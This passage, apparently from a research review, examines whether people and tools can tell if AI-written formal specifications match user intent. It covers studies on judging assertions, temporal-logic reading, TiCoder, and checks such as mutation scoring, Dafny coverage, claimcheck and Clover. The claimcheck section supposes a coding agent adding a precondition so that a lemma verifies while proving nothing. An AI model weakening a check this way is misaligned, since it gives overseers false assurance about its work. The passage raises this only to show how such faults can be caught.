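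Zietsman's results count against his argument if it is taken literally. Over the three experiments, the reviewers found the planted fault in 101 of 150 reviews without a specification. They couldn't have found it by checking the code only against itself, because a function that applies one flat tax rate is internally consistent. They must have inferred the intended behaviour from names, comments and general knowledge. Small clues can matter a lot, as when Amazon Q found the fault in the gas function every time until Zietsman removed an unused import, and then in only two of five reviews.

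A more defensible version of the argument is that a reviewer without a specification has to guess the intent and check the code against that guess. The guess is good when the user wants what most people would want, but poor when the code must follow a rule that is obscure or exists only in a company's internal policy.

The scenarios caught all 15 faults, but Zietsman wrote them to target faults he already knew about. A real team would have to think of the relevant case in advance. The experiments are also very small. Zietsman is the only author, the functions were chosen to test his hypothesis, and Claude proposed the design. The reviewers saw only faulty functions, so the results don't show how often they would object to correct code.

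None of the experiments deliberately gave an AI reviewer a specification. The second came closest, by accident, because the comments in the functions stated the conventions and Claude compared the code with them. When Zietsman discovered this, he replaced the comments with neutral descriptions and started again.

Other evidence on reviewers that have a specification is mixed. Zietsman cites two studies by Jin and Chen in which models often judged that correct code violated its English requirements, and did so more often when the prompt asked for more elaborate reasoning. He also cites an industrial trial by Wang and colleagues in which developers adopted 90.9% more of a reviewer's suggestions when the review used human-written specifications, though this figure doesn't measure how many faults the reviewer found.

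A reviewing model could also write its own specification and have a verifier check the code against it. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) includes a method called RULER, in which the model works out the expected preconditions and postconditions from the English requirement before it uses the code. This should make the model less likely to copy a fault from the code into the specification. But later steps use the code, and the model can still misread the requirement.

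## Can people tell whether a specification says what they meant?

The user has to approve the specification, no matter who writes it, because only the user knows the intent. That approval means little if the user would approve a wrong specification just as readily. Experiments suggest that many programmers would, and that people do better when they answer a tool's questions about particular cases.

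### Judging assertions

One of the HumanEval problems asks for a function, `has_close_elements`, that reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, give an example of a postcondition that a model might write for it. With `ret` as the function's result, it amounts to this:

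```python
if ret:
    assert any(i != j and abs(i - j) < threshold
               for i in numbers for j in numbers)
```

In words, if the function returns True, some pair of numbers in the list must be closer together than the threshold. The condition `i != j` is meant to stop a number being compared with itself. But `i` and `j` are values, not positions in the list, so the condition also skips pairs of equal numbers at different positions.

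For the list [1.0, 1.0] and a threshold of 0.5, the right answer is True, because the two numbers are 0 apart. If the function returns True, Python runs the assertion. Every choice of `i` and `j` gives two equal values, so no pair meets the condition, `any` is false, and the assertion rejects the right answer. If the function wrongly returns False, Python skips the assertion and nothing fails.

The assertion is too strict because of the equal numbers, and too weak because it accepts False for every list. Comparing positions and checking both answers repairs it:

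```python
assert ret == any(abs(numbers[a] - numbers[b]) < threshold
                  for a in range(len(numbers)) for b in range(a))
```

Testing the faulty version on an ordinary list such as [1.0, 2.0, 2.3] wouldn't reveal the first fault, which appears only when every close pair consists of equal numbers. In Kaufman and Murali's survey, only 18% of the participants who judged an incorrect assertion for this function recognised that it was incorrect.

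The survey had 86 participants who could read Python, two thirds of them professional developers. It used 26 HumanEval functions, each with one correct and one incorrect postcondition from the dataset of Endres and colleagues (Endres also co-authored the survey). Each participant received ten items, each containing a function, its description in English, a postcondition and, in most cases, a comment explaining the postcondition. Participants had to assume the function was right and decide whether the postcondition described it accurately.

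Participants recognised 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones; random guessing would have got about 50% of each right. Their average confidence was close to 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 in all cases. Experience in programming, in Python or in writing assertions made no detectable difference.

At these rates, a reviewer's approval is weak evidence that a postcondition is correct. With Endres and colleagues' simple prompt, 23% of GPT-4's postconditions rejected some correct result. If reviewers accepted 74% of the good postconditions and 51% of the bad ones, as in the survey, the share of bad ones would fall from 23% to 17% among those approved, and reviewers would discard 26% of the good ones.

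Participants who correctly rejected an incorrect postcondition took 123 seconds on average, compared with 97 seconds for those who wrongly accepted one. For correct postconditions, right and wrong answers took about the same time. Kaufman and Murali suggest that people may lean towards accepting what an AI has written, or that finding a fault may be harder than confirming that there is none.

The largest gap was on a function that returns the sorted, unique elements common to two lists, `l1` and `l2`:

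```python
# Correct, according to the survey
assert all(i in l1 and i in l2 for i in ret) and ret == sorted(set(ret))
# Incorrect
assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1
                      if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
```

Of the participants who saw the first version, 92% accepted it. Only 10% of those who saw the second noticed it was wrong. For the lists [1,1,2] and [1,4], the function should return [1], but the second version requires [1,1] because it goes through `l1`, where 1 appears twice.

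The first version is also flawed because, like the second, it accepts an empty list whatever the inputs are. The survey still counts the first version as correct because it never rejects a right result. In this study, "incorrect" means too strict, so a postcondition could be far too weak and still count as correct.

There is only indirect evidence on whether people can tell that a specification is too weak. Participants also rated how completely each postcondition captured the function's behaviour, and correct postconditions that catch a larger share of wrong programs tended to get higher ratings. Kaufman and Murali conclude that developers have an intuitive understanding of completeness, but the correlation was only 0.18, which is too low for the ratings to be much help in deciding whether to approve a particular specification.

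Participants were better at judging assertions that checked a type or required two numbers to be equal. They seemed to do worse on implications ("if the answer is True, then ...") and on properties of individual elements, though the evidence for this is weaker. An assertion's complexity didn't explain why participants missed its faults.

### Explanations in English

Kaufman and Murali preregistered the prediction that comments would help people judge postconditions, depending on the comments' quality. They wrote or selected comments that matched the postcondition exactly, were stricter than it, left something out, or both added and omitted conditions. A fifth group of items had no comment.

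Even the exact comments didn't significantly improve participants' judgements compared with having no comments. Participants spent about 20 seconds longer on items with an exact comment, perhaps comparing it with the code.

Incomplete comments seemed to do harm. Accuracy was 54% with them and 63% with no comment, while confidence was higher with them (4.25 versus 3.99). Their accuracy was significantly lower statistically only when compared with exact comments (p = 0.037), and Kaufman and Murali didn't correct for multiple comparisons. The gap between correct and incorrect postconditions is much firmer evidence, even though they hadn't set out to study it.

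Comments that omit a condition are probably a common kind of bad explanation, since a summary is supposed to omit things. This is a problem for tools that show users only English instead of the formal text, such as the translator described in *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026).

Formal annotations can help readers who don't have to judge them. Kaufman and Murali cite a study by Wu and colleagues in which people understood a program better with the help of assertions that a verifier had already proved.

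### How programmers check an assertion

Kaufman and Murali then watched ten more programmers think aloud about five of the functions, three with large differences between the correct and incorrect postconditions and two with small ones. Most began with the English description or the comment and used the code to confirm what they expected. They judged the postconditions in five ways, often combining several:

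- comparing each clause of the postcondition with a requirement in the function or its description;
- following the data through the postcondition;
- trying an example that should pass;
- trying an example that might fail;
- going by intuition.

Comparing clauses worked well when the two texts had the same structure. For example, one participant noticed that a postcondition for a function about whole numbers was missing the requirement that its inputs be whole. Comparison does not help in the same way with the condition `i != j`, which looks like a clause that a careful programmer would add. A reader has to think of equal numbers to see what is wrong with it.

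Participants judged a postcondition incorrect 29 times, and in 18 of these cases they used an example that fails. But in 14 of the 18, they already suspected the postcondition was incorrect and used the example to confirm it. Intuition played a part in 12 of the 50 judgements, including 7 of the 11 that were wrong.

These ten participants were right 78% of the time. The survey's participants would have scored about 56% on the same functions with the same mix of correct and incorrect postconditions. Having to explain their reasoning to a researcher may make people more careful, but ten participants are too few to be sure, and all of them had exact comments to read.

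The survey is the most direct test so far of whether programmers can review specifications written by AI, but its conditions differ from real use. The functions are short, the postconditions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the survey was designed so that half of them were wrong. Newer models presumably write fewer bad specifications, but that might also make reviewers less watchful. Participants also judged the assertions against a correct implementation they were shown, not against their own intent. Real users know better what they want but have no correct program to compare with.

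### Reading temporal logic

Specifications for robots and other systems that run over time often use *temporal logic*, which adds operators about time to ordinary logic. Linear temporal logic (LTL) has four main ones:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `G x` | x holds in every state from now on |
| `F x` | x holds in at least one state, now or later |
| `X x` | x holds in the next state |
| `x U y` | y holds at some point, and x holds until then |

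*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen et al., 2022) examines how people read formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL). The interest came from a robotics talk in which the speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL and nobody in the audience spotted it, although they knew something of the subject. The study tested students on a logic course and researchers who had used LTL. Participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas, and decided whether a given sequence of states, called a *trace*, satisfied a formula.

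| Group | Wrong when translating a formula into English | Wrong when writing a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

Reading formulas was easier than writing them for every group, which is an argument for letting a model write the formula and a person read it. But even the researchers misread about one formula in seven.

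The most common misreading concerned *until*. `Red U Green` requires the green light to come on eventually, but half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 thought that red could stay on forever without green ever coming on. The confusion comes partly from English, where "wait here until I call" doesn't guarantee a call. Other readers thought that red had to go off once green came on, which the formula doesn't require.

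Another misreading involves a case like the bank transfer that never moves any money. The formula `G(Red => X(not Red) and X(X(Red)))` requires that whenever the red light is on, it is off in the next state and on again in the one after. Eight answers described this as a light that blinks forever, but a light that never comes on also satisfies the formula, because the rule applies only when the light is on. Greenman and colleagues suspect that participants might have avoided this mistake if the question had also asked for one trace that satisfies the formula and one that doesn't.

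These participants had at least learned the notation. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) recruited 62 adults, only 13 of whom rated themselves as familiar with formal methods. The title refers to signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for quantities that vary over time. The researchers had reviewed 25 papers claiming that people could interpret temporal logic specifications, and found none that tested the claim on anyone but its authors.

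Participants saw a grid on which a blue team played capture the flag, and a specification for the blue team's plans. They chose one of three answers: every plan that meets the specification wins, no plan can meet it, or some plan meets it but loses. The third answer is right when the specification is too weak, for example when it requires blue to fetch the flag and come home but doesn't mention an opponent in the way.

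Participants each judged 30 cases, with payment for every right answer, and got 45% right on average. Guessing would give 33%. They did fairly well on specifications that guaranteed a win but were wrong more often than right on those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people stopped once they found one winning plan, although the question was about all plans.

Participants saw the specifications as formulas, as decision trees, or in English with one condition per line. They preferred the English, but it didn't make them significantly more accurate, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem. The 13 participants familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but they were just as confident when wrong as when right.

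Older studies of Z, a specification language based on set theory, found something similar. Siu and colleagues report that, in work by Vinter and colleagues, trained computer scientists often applied everyday reasoning habits to Z, especially when a specification referred to real-world things. Years of experience predicted their accuracy better than type of training. In a study by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer, students on a specification course interpreted Z symbols correctly 89% of the time, but incomplete operations only 63%.

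Kaufman and Murali found that people tend to approve specifications that are too strict, and Siu and colleagues found the same tendency for specifications that are too weak. Approving a weak specification is more worrying for AI-generated code, because nothing later in the process is guaranteed to expose the mistake.

### TiCoder: asking about cases where programs disagree

TiCoder avoids asking the user to read a general statement at all. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced the system, and Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tested it on people. It works as follows:

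1. The user describes a function in English.
2. A model writes many candidate programs and many candidate tests, each with an input and an expected output.
3. TiCoder runs every test on every program and records which programs pass.
4. It picks the test that splits the programs most evenly and asks the user whether the expected output is right.
5. If the user says yes, it discards the programs that give a different output. If the user says no, it discards the programs that give this one.
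6. It repeats steps 4 and 5 with the remaining programs, then returns these in ranked order together with the tests that the user approved.

TiCoder measures how evenly a test splits the programs that pass from those that fail by dividing the smaller group by the larger. An equal split scores 1, and a test that every program passes scores 0. An even split is useful because either answer removes many programs.

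Suppose the model has written eight programs for "remove duplicates". Four keep one copy of each number in the original order, one keeps one copy but also sorts the list, and three remove every number that occurs more than once. Three tests would score as follows:

| Test | Programs that pass | Programs that fail | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1,2,3] should give [1,2,3] | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| [1,2,3,2,4] should give [1,3,4] | 3 | 5 | 0.6 |
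| [3,1,3] should give [3,1] | 4 | 4 | 1 |

TiCoder presents the last test first. A user who wants repeated numbers removed entirely expects [1], so they answer no, which eliminates four programs. Among the remaining four, the second test separates the sorting program from the three correct ones, and a yes eliminates the sorting program. The user has resolved the ambiguity in two answers, without reading code or knowing in advance that the request was ambiguous.

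In another version of TiCoder, the user supplies the right output instead of saying yes or no. The answer [1] to the first question would leave only the three right programs. Users can also say that an input is invalid, in which case TiCoder discards nothing, and this can waste a question. For example, the highest-scoring test for a function that divides by the length of a list used an empty list, on which the reference solution itself crashes.

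### The TiCoder user study

Fakhoury and colleagues tested both versions on 15 programmers. Lahiri, a co-author, later described them as professional developers, but the 2024 paper lists nine as academics. Each participant did three tasks, each with a different assistant and a 15-minute limit. Every task started with five programs from GPT-3.5 or the benchmark, only one of which was correct. Participants had to say which of the programs they saw was correct, if any.

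The first assistant showed all five programs. The other two first asked about two tests, either by posing yes-or-no questions or by requesting the output, and then showed the programs consistent with the answers.

| Measure | Five programs, no questions | Yes-or-no questions | User supplies the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Cognitive load (0 to 100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |
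| Time in seconds | 328 | 284 | 254 |

The improvement from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, but the improvement from 40% to 64% was not. Participants reported significantly lower cognitive load with both versions of TiCoder. The differences in time were not significant, so answering the questions didn't noticeably slow people down.

Each assistant was used 15 times, so 40% is six right answers and 84% is about 13. The difference is large, but it comes from three short functions. Fakhoury and colleagues also chose the tests in advance so that each would eliminate one or two wrong programs, which nobody can guarantee in ordinary use.

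One task was to find the smallest missing number in a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list [1,2,4,6], the answer is 0. Everyone who was shown 0 as a proposed answer accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the answer themselves incorrectly wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues note that if the model had proposed 3, people might have accepted that too.

But in another task, the participants who had to answer yes or no all rejected both proposed outputs, which were wrong. One of the outputs accepted "Hello_world" as two sequences of lowercase letters.

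If a user answers a question wrongly, TiCoder discards every correct program. The researchers therefore point out that users need a way to skip questions. The danger is greatest with unusual inputs, where programs are also most likely to produce different outputs.

No replication of the user study seems to have appeared. The 2025 survey *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* cites the study and suggests comparing asking users a few targeted questions with having them approve every test. This comparison would show how much of the benefit comes from choosing the questions well.

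### TiCoder with a simulated user

Fakhoury and colleagues also ran TiCoder on two collections of Python problems, using the reference solutions instead of a user to answer its questions. With GPT-4 on HumanEval, the top-ranked program was correct for 61% of problems before any questions, 76% after one yes-or-no question, and 79% after five.

The paper reports an average gain of about 46 percentage points after five questions when the simulated user supplies outputs, but the results it prints for its seven models average between 33 and 34 points. Either figure is an upper limit, because the simulated user's answers come from the reference solution, so no question is ever misread.

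Part of the gain probably doesn't depend on the user, because the baseline is a single program, while TiCoder ranks 100 programs by how many generated tests they pass. The 2022 paper compared TiCoder with CodeT, which ranks programs in a similar way without asking the user anything. TiCoder overtook CodeT after one question on one collection and after two on the other.

In the 2022 results, the first proposed test was right for 61% of problems in one collection and 73% in the other, so users would regularly have to reject an output that a model had presented as plausible.

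TiCoder depends on disagreement between programs. If all eight programs for "remove duplicates" keep one copy of each number, no test can distinguish them, and TiCoder has no basis for favoring a question that would expose the misreading. Better models may write programs that are more alike, which would be harmless when they are all correct but would hide a shared mistake. In *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026), a system that asks users to resolve disagreements between candidate assertions needed to ask in only a few cases.

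### Examples or general statements?

The results seem to favour examples. People accepted about half of the faulty assertions in Kaufman and Murali's survey, but most got TiCoder's yes-or-no questions right. The two percentages can't be set side by side, though, and neither can those from the temporal-logic studies:

| Study | What people had to decide | Possible answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
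| Kaufman and Murali | Whether an assertion fits a function | 2 | 74% for correct assertions, 49% for incorrect ones |
| Siu and colleagues | Whether every permitted plan wins | 3 | 45% |
| Greenman and colleagues | What a formula means in English | Unlimited | 76% to 85% |
| Fakhoury and colleagues | Which program, if any, is right | Up to 6 | 40% without questions, 64% or 84% with them |

Guessing would give the right answer half the time in the first study and hardly ever in the third. The participants range from members of the public to researchers in formal methods. More importantly, the TiCoder figures are for choosing a program after tests have removed some wrong ones, not for judging a specification. If a test happens to remove the most tempting wrong program, a participant can choose correctly without understanding the request any better.

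Greenman and colleagues' study comes closer to a fair comparison because the same people worked with both formulas and particular traces. In the largest group, 23% of translations into English were wrong, while Greenman and colleagues identified misreadings in 64 of 513 answers about traces (12%). For the experienced researchers who took part, the figures were 15% and about 3%. But the formulas weren't matched for difficulty, and a trace question has only two possible answers, so some people will have got it right by luck or for the wrong reason.

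One would also expect examples to be easier to judge than general statements, because the reader only has to know what they want in one case. To approve a general statement, they have to consider every case it covers, including the ones that don't come to mind. With examples, the tool has to find the case instead of the reader.

The same method can work on specifications instead of programs. In Roy and Huang (2026), *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, the learner keeps a large set of formulas that fit the user's answers so far and looks for a trace on which two of them disagree. For example, suppose a robot must deliver each object before picking up the next, and a weaker formula requires only that a delivery follows every pickup. The weaker formula allows the sequence "pickup, pickup, deliver", so the user rules it out by rejecting that sequence.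 When the learner compared every rival formula, it identified all 36 target formulas, with an average of fewer than seven questions beyond the ten initial traces.

A program that knew the target formula gave all those answers, so the experiment didn't test how well people would do. It also assumes that the user can label every trace correctly. One wrong label could eliminate the right formula, just as one wrong answer makes TiCoder discard the right programs.

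Examples can't replace the general statement, since a verifier needs a rule to prove, but they may help people check the rule. A reader who overlooks the fault in `i != j` would be much more likely to notice it if asked, "for [1.0, 1.0] and a threshold of 0.5, this assertion rejects the answer True; is that what you want?" Siu and colleagues recommend testing a similar approach that shows example executions next to the specification. They also suggest letting people choose between several specifications instead of asking whether a single one is valid, which might weaken the tendency to approve.

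None of these experiments had one group review a specification while another reviewed the code for the same task. Kaufman and Murali's participants saw both, and TiCoder's control group had only code and a request in English. The experiments therefore don't show whether people judge a specification more accurately than the code it describes.

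## Which faulty specifications can a machine detect?

Since people approve so many faulty specifications, it would help if software found some of the faults first. Software can't compare a specification directly with the user's intent, but it can compare it with other things that should match it, such as outputs known to be correct, the code, the original English, or a second specification written by another model.

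### Altering the right answers

The simplest check automates what the table for "remove duplicates" did by hand, which was to try a specification on several possible outputs. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, worked out a version for Dafny. It starts from a set of tests, each a pair (i, o) of an input and a right output, and has two parts:

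- The specification must accept every pair (i, o). If it rejects one, either it is too strict or the test is wrong.
- A script changes each output o into several wrong outputs o′. The score is the number of altered pairs (i, o′) that the specification rejects, divided by the number of altered pairs. The specification "true" scores 0.

Neither part needs an implementation. Python assertions can run on each pair, but a Dafny contract may contain a condition on all whole numbers, which no computer can test one by one. Lahiri's script therefore generates a dummy method that only returns the pair's output, and the verifier tries to prove that this method meets the contract.

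One of the tasks was to find the elements that two arrays share. GPT-4 had written a contract that forbids repeated numbers in the result and also has this clause, shown here with shorter names:

```dafny
ensures forall n :: n in res ==> InArray(a, n) && InArray(b, n)
```

In words, everything in the result is in both arrays. Misu and colleagues, who compiled the collection of Dafny programs that Lahiri used, had reviewed this contract and labelled it "strong", their highest grade. One of the tests has the arrays [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10], for which the right result is [4,5]. The contract treats some possible results as follows, first as GPT-4 wrote it and then with `<==>` in place of `==>` in this clause:

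| Result | With `==>` | With `<==>` |
|---|---|---|
| [4,5] | accepted | accepted |
| [5,4] | accepted | accepted |
| [6] | rejected | rejected |
| [4,5,5] | rejected | rejected |
| [4] | accepted | rejected |
| [] | accepted | rejected |

The arrow `==>` means "if ... then". Every number in the result must be in both arrays, but a number in both arrays need not be in the result, so an empty list satisfies the contract for any input. The double arrow means "if and only if", so a result that lacks the 5 now fails. GPT-4's version scored 0.6 because it accepted altered results such as [4].

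Lahiri's prototype could process only 64 of the 153 specifications in the collection. With a few exceptions, those that humans had labelled strong scored above 0.66 and those labelled weak scored below. The exceptions included at least two more specifications that were weaker than their label. One, for finding the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, required only that the result be at least as large as every difference. For [1,4,9], it accepted the right answer, 8, but also 1,000. The other, for removing one array's elements from another, accepted an empty list for the same reason as before.

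In three other cases, a specification labelled strong rejected the expected output, and the mistake turned out to be in the test. Misu and colleagues had copied the tests from Python by hand, and one gave the cube of 5 as 25. (In his 2026 article, Lahiri counts two such cases and describes the specifications as inconsistent, but the 2024 paper lists three and places the errors in the tests.)

The prototype failed on the other specifications partly because of its crude parser and partly because SMT solvers are bad at this kind of question. To confirm that 97 is prime, for example, a solver has to check every smaller number, which it doesn't do automatically. The score also counts a failed proof as a rejection, although a verifier can fail to prove a true statement. Lahiri argues that this should seldom matter, since the verifier has just completed a nearly identical proof for the right output.

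A specification with a perfect score can still have two kinds of fault. The first involves inputs that no test covers. "Shared elements" is ambiguous. For [1,2,2] and [2,2,3], the user might want [2] or [2,2], and the repaired contract requires [2]. None of the three tests for this task has a repeated number in either array, so the repaired contract would score 1 even if the user wanted [2,2].

A second problem is that Lahiri's script never produces some kinds of wrong output. For lists, it drops an element or inserts a random one but never changes the order, so the two-line postcondition for "remove duplicates" would lose no points for accepting a reversed list. Lahiri's later article recommends alterations that resemble the mistakes people and models actually make, but these are harder to automate than adding or subtracting a random number.

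### Contradictions and unused clauses

A contradictory postcondition usually gives itself away, because no code can meet it and the proof fails. It is more dangerous when the verifier takes the contract on trust, as it does for a function that nobody has written yet. Tomb and Joshi (2025), in *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*, give this example, in which `Find` should return the position of `x` between two positions in a list:

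```dafny
function {:axiom} Find(xs: seq<int>, x: int, beg: int, end: int): (i: int)
  requires 0 <= beg < |xs| && 0 <= end < |xs|
  ensures beg < i < end
  ensures xs[i] == x

method CallFind() {
  var xs := [42, 43];
  var i := Find(xs, 47, 0, 1);
  assert xs[i] == 45;
}
```

The list contains 42 and 43, the program searches it for 47, and Dafny proves that the element the program found is 45. The call passes the positions 0 and 1, and the first `ensures` clause requires the result to be strictly between them, but no whole number is. `{:axiom}` makes Dafny assume the contract anyway. Any statement follows from a false assumption, so the proof succeeds.

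Tomb and Joshi trace the problem to the first `ensures` clause, but changing it to `beg <= i <= end` wouldn't be enough. The second clause requires the element at position `i` to be 47, and the list has no 47, so the verifier would still accept the false assertion. The contract also needs to cover a search that finds nothing.

Since version 4.4, Dafny can warn when a proof succeeds because its assumptions contradict each other, using information that the solver already has. A proof succeeds when the solver finds that the assumptions and the *negation* of the statement can't all be true at once. Many solvers can also list the formulas they needed to reach this conflict, and this list is called an *unsatisfiable core*. If the negated statement isn't in the core, the assumptions conflict with each other, and the verifier would have proved the opposite statement just as easily. Some older tools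 instead insert `assert false` at various points and check whether the verifier can prove it, which takes extra proofs.

The same list shows which parts of a contract and program the proof never used. Tomb and Joshi call a part *covered* if some change to it could make verification fail. What an uncovered part means depends on its type:

| Uncovered part | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| A statement to be proved | The assumptions are contradictory, or the program can never reach this point |
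| A precondition | The precondition is unnecessary, or a mistake has made it irrelevant |
| A line of code | The contract doesn't constrain this line, or the program never reaches it |

Their second example is a binary search, which finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part still to be searched. The contract requires the list to be sorted but has no postcondition, so Dafny checks little beyond whether the search stays within the list. It does so even when the list is unsorted, so the precondition is uncovered. The lines that return the answer are also uncovered, since the method could return any number without breaking the proof. A reader who saw both warnings would probably realise that the contract doesn't require the method to return the right position.

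Coverage is less helpful for the bank transfer, whose first Dafny contract accepted a method that moves no money. One line of the body subtracts the amount from the sender's balance, and another adds it to the receiver's. Changing either line alone would break the rule that the total stays the same, so both lines are covered. The method would still pass if both lines were deleted, but the analysis does not include that change.

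Dafny could report the precondition `a != b` as unused, which might be a clue that the contract is missing a clause. The precondition excludes transfers from an account to itself, but both postconditions would hold for such a transfer anyway, because the balance goes down and comes back up. Only the missing clause, that the sender's balance falls by the amount, needs the precondition. The warning may not appear, though, because solvers don't guarantee the shortest possible list of assumptions and may include one that the proof didn't need.

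Dafny's developers estimate that the analysis adds about 30% to verification time, and they report useful warnings on every large codebase they tried. They add that programmers often leave code unconstrained on purpose, such as when they only want a proof that the program won't crash. The analysis can list what the contract leaves unconstrained, but a person has to decide whether that was deliberate.

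### Translating the specification back into English

Unlike these two methods, claimcheck uses the English request. The tool comes from Midspiral, which also makes LemmaScript. In Midspiral's announcement, *New open tool*, fernanda writes that a colleague built claimcheck for a hackathon to narrow the gap between what a proof guarantees and what the user wanted guaranteed.

The tool's documentation, reproduced on Socket's *claimcheck* page in a catalogue of software packages, describes the procedure. A person or coding agent supplies a list of claims, each pairing a requirement in English with a Dafny lemma that is supposed to express it. One model translates all the lemmas into English without seeing the requirements. A second model compares each translation with its requirement and either confirms or disputes the claim. One of the documentation's examples pairs the requirement "The counter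 value is always non-negative" with this lemma:

```dafny
lemma CounterNonNegative(m: int)
  requires Inv(m)
  ensures m >= 0
{}
```

`Inv` is a condition that the program is supposed to maintain. Suppose a coding agent couldn't prove the lemma and added the line `requires m >= 0`. Dafny would then accept the lemma, because it now states only that a non-negative number is non-negative. A model that had just read the requirement might well be biased by it and summarise the lemma as "the counter is never negative". A model that hadn't read the requirement is more likely to report the extra condition, and comparing its summary with the requirement would then show that the lemma proves nothing about the counter.

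This tendency to read a text in light of what one has already seen is called anchoring, and the documentation gives it as the reason for hiding the requirement. The lemma's name still reveals the requirement, though. Clover, a system described below, renames a function to `foo` before a model writes code from its contract.

Midspiral tested three variants of claimcheck on 36 pairs from five small programs. Eight of the lemmas were deliberately bad. Some were true of everything, some had weakened postconditions, and some covered only some cases.

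| Variant | How it separates the two tasks | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Two passes | Different models, and the first never sees the requirement | 104 of 108 (96%) |
| Single prompt | One model, with an instruction to translate first | 31 of 36 (86%) |
| Claude Code | No separation | 25 of 36 (69%) |

A tool that confirmed every claim would get 28 of 36 right (78%), so the variant without separation did worse than no check. That fits the anchoring explanation but doesn't establish it, because the variants also differ in their models, instructions and output format, and two of them ran only once. The documentation attributes part of Claude Code's poor score to its general-purpose instructions.

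The 96% comes from three runs with four errors in total, and the documentation doesn't separate wrong confirmations of bad lemmas from false alarms. The runs included 24 verdicts on bad lemmas, so anywhere from none to a sixth of those verdicts were wrong.

The bad lemmas were also planted, and a model's natural mistakes may be subtler. *claimcheck* (2026), a research paper about the tool, notes that labelled pairs of requirements and formal statements are scarce and that existing ones are "made by damage". The paper traces the idea of translating back to Wu and colleagues' observation that OpenAI's Codex translated formal mathematics into English far more reliably than the reverse. But it also cites a less favourable result from Mathesis, a system for writing mathematical statements in Lean. On hand-labelled statements, translating back scored 0.65 and the competing method 0.85 on F1, a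 measure that penalises both missed faults and false alarms.

All these tools have a weak point in that they rely on a model to compare two English texts. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) avoids this by adding a third translation. A model translates the English into a formula, the formula into new English, and the new English into a second formula. A solver then checks whether the two formulas are logically equivalent. The paper treats equivalence as "necessary but not sufficient" for a faithful translation.

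The request "remove duplicates" shows why comparing the two formulas isn't sufficient. Suppose the user wants repeated numbers removed entirely, but the first formula keeps one copy of each. The English translation of that formula will be something like "each number appears once in the result", and the second formula will match the first because it is written from that English alone. claimcheck does return to the original request, but it would probably confirm the claim, because "each number appears once" looks like a good paraphrase of "remove duplicates".

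Translating back also does not detect requirements that are wrong to begin with. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) applied the three-translation method to 64 safety requirements for dialysis machines, and all 64 passed. A solver that checked the same requirements for logical problems found defects in the requirements themselves, which faithful translation had preserved.

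### Agreement between code, comment and contract

Clover (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), developed at Stanford and VMware, extends the comparison to three texts: the code, its contract and a comment that describes the function in English. It checks each pair in both directions, and a program has to pass all six checks. In one, Dafny verifies that the code meets the contract. In each of the other five, Clover gives GPT-4 only one of the texts, has it write a new version of another, and compares the result with the original.

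Sun and colleagues' example is a function that returns the largest number in a list. Its two postconditions are that no element is larger than the result and that the result is in the list. If somebody deletes the second, the correct code still passes Dafny's verification, although the contract would now accept 1,000 as the largest number in [1,4,9]. Clover also has GPT-4 write new code from the weakened contract, but GPT-4 is likely to recognise the task and write an ordinary maximum function. That function behaves exactly like the original, so this check passes too. GPT-4 then writes a new contract from the comment, "Returns the maximum value m present in the array a". The new contract will probably include both postconditions, and when Dafny can't prove it equivalent to the weakened one, Clover rejects the program.

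Sun and colleagues tested Clover on 60 textbook programs and on damaged versions of each. In the results below, Clover passed a check if it succeeded at least once in ten tries. The last two columns cover programs with a weakened contract and programs with a contract and comment weakened in the same way.

| Check | Method of comparison | Correct programs accepted (of 60) | Weak contract rejected (of 60) | Weak contract and comment rejected (of 60) |
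|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code meets contract | Dafny | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| New code from contract | Five test inputs | 57 | 16 | 21 |
| New contract from comment | Dafny | 53 | 60 | 30 |
| New comment from contract | GPT-4 | 60 | 13 | 4 |
| New comment from code | GPT-4 | 60 | 0 | 43 |
| New code from comment | Five test inputs | 56 | 4 | 18 |
| All six | | 52 | 60 | 60 |

Clover also rejected every program in two other groups, one with altered comments and one in which the code and contract matched each other but not the comment. With a single attempt at each check, it accepted only 45 of the correct programs. Most wrong rejections happened because GPT-4 failed to write valid Dafny, which newer models are better at.

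The checks together did better than most of them did alone. The check meant to expose weak contracts, which involves writing new code from the contract, caught only 16 of 60. GPT-4 compared comments leniently and often overlooked missing or added information. Dafny's comparisons were much stricter.

The last column also suggests that some rejections were lucky. The contract and the comment matched in those programs, so writing a contract from the comment should have reproduced the original contract, but the check that does this rejected 30 of them. A better model might succeed on more of them, and some of the damaged programs might then pass all six checks. The table doesn't show how many, because it doesn't list which checks caught which programs.

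Clover has also found faults that nobody planted. Sun and colleagues ran it on 50 programs that Misu and colleagues had translated from Python by hand. Seventeen were outside Clover's scope. Of the other 33, it accepted 24, all of them correct, and rejected nine. Six of the nine were wrong, five because their comments contradicted their preconditions and one because its postcondition was far too weak. When GPT-4 wrote both the code and the contract from a comment, with up to 20 attempts, it got at least one attempt right for 41 of the 60 textbook tasks. Clover accepted a correct attempt for 39 of the tasks and no incorrect attempts.

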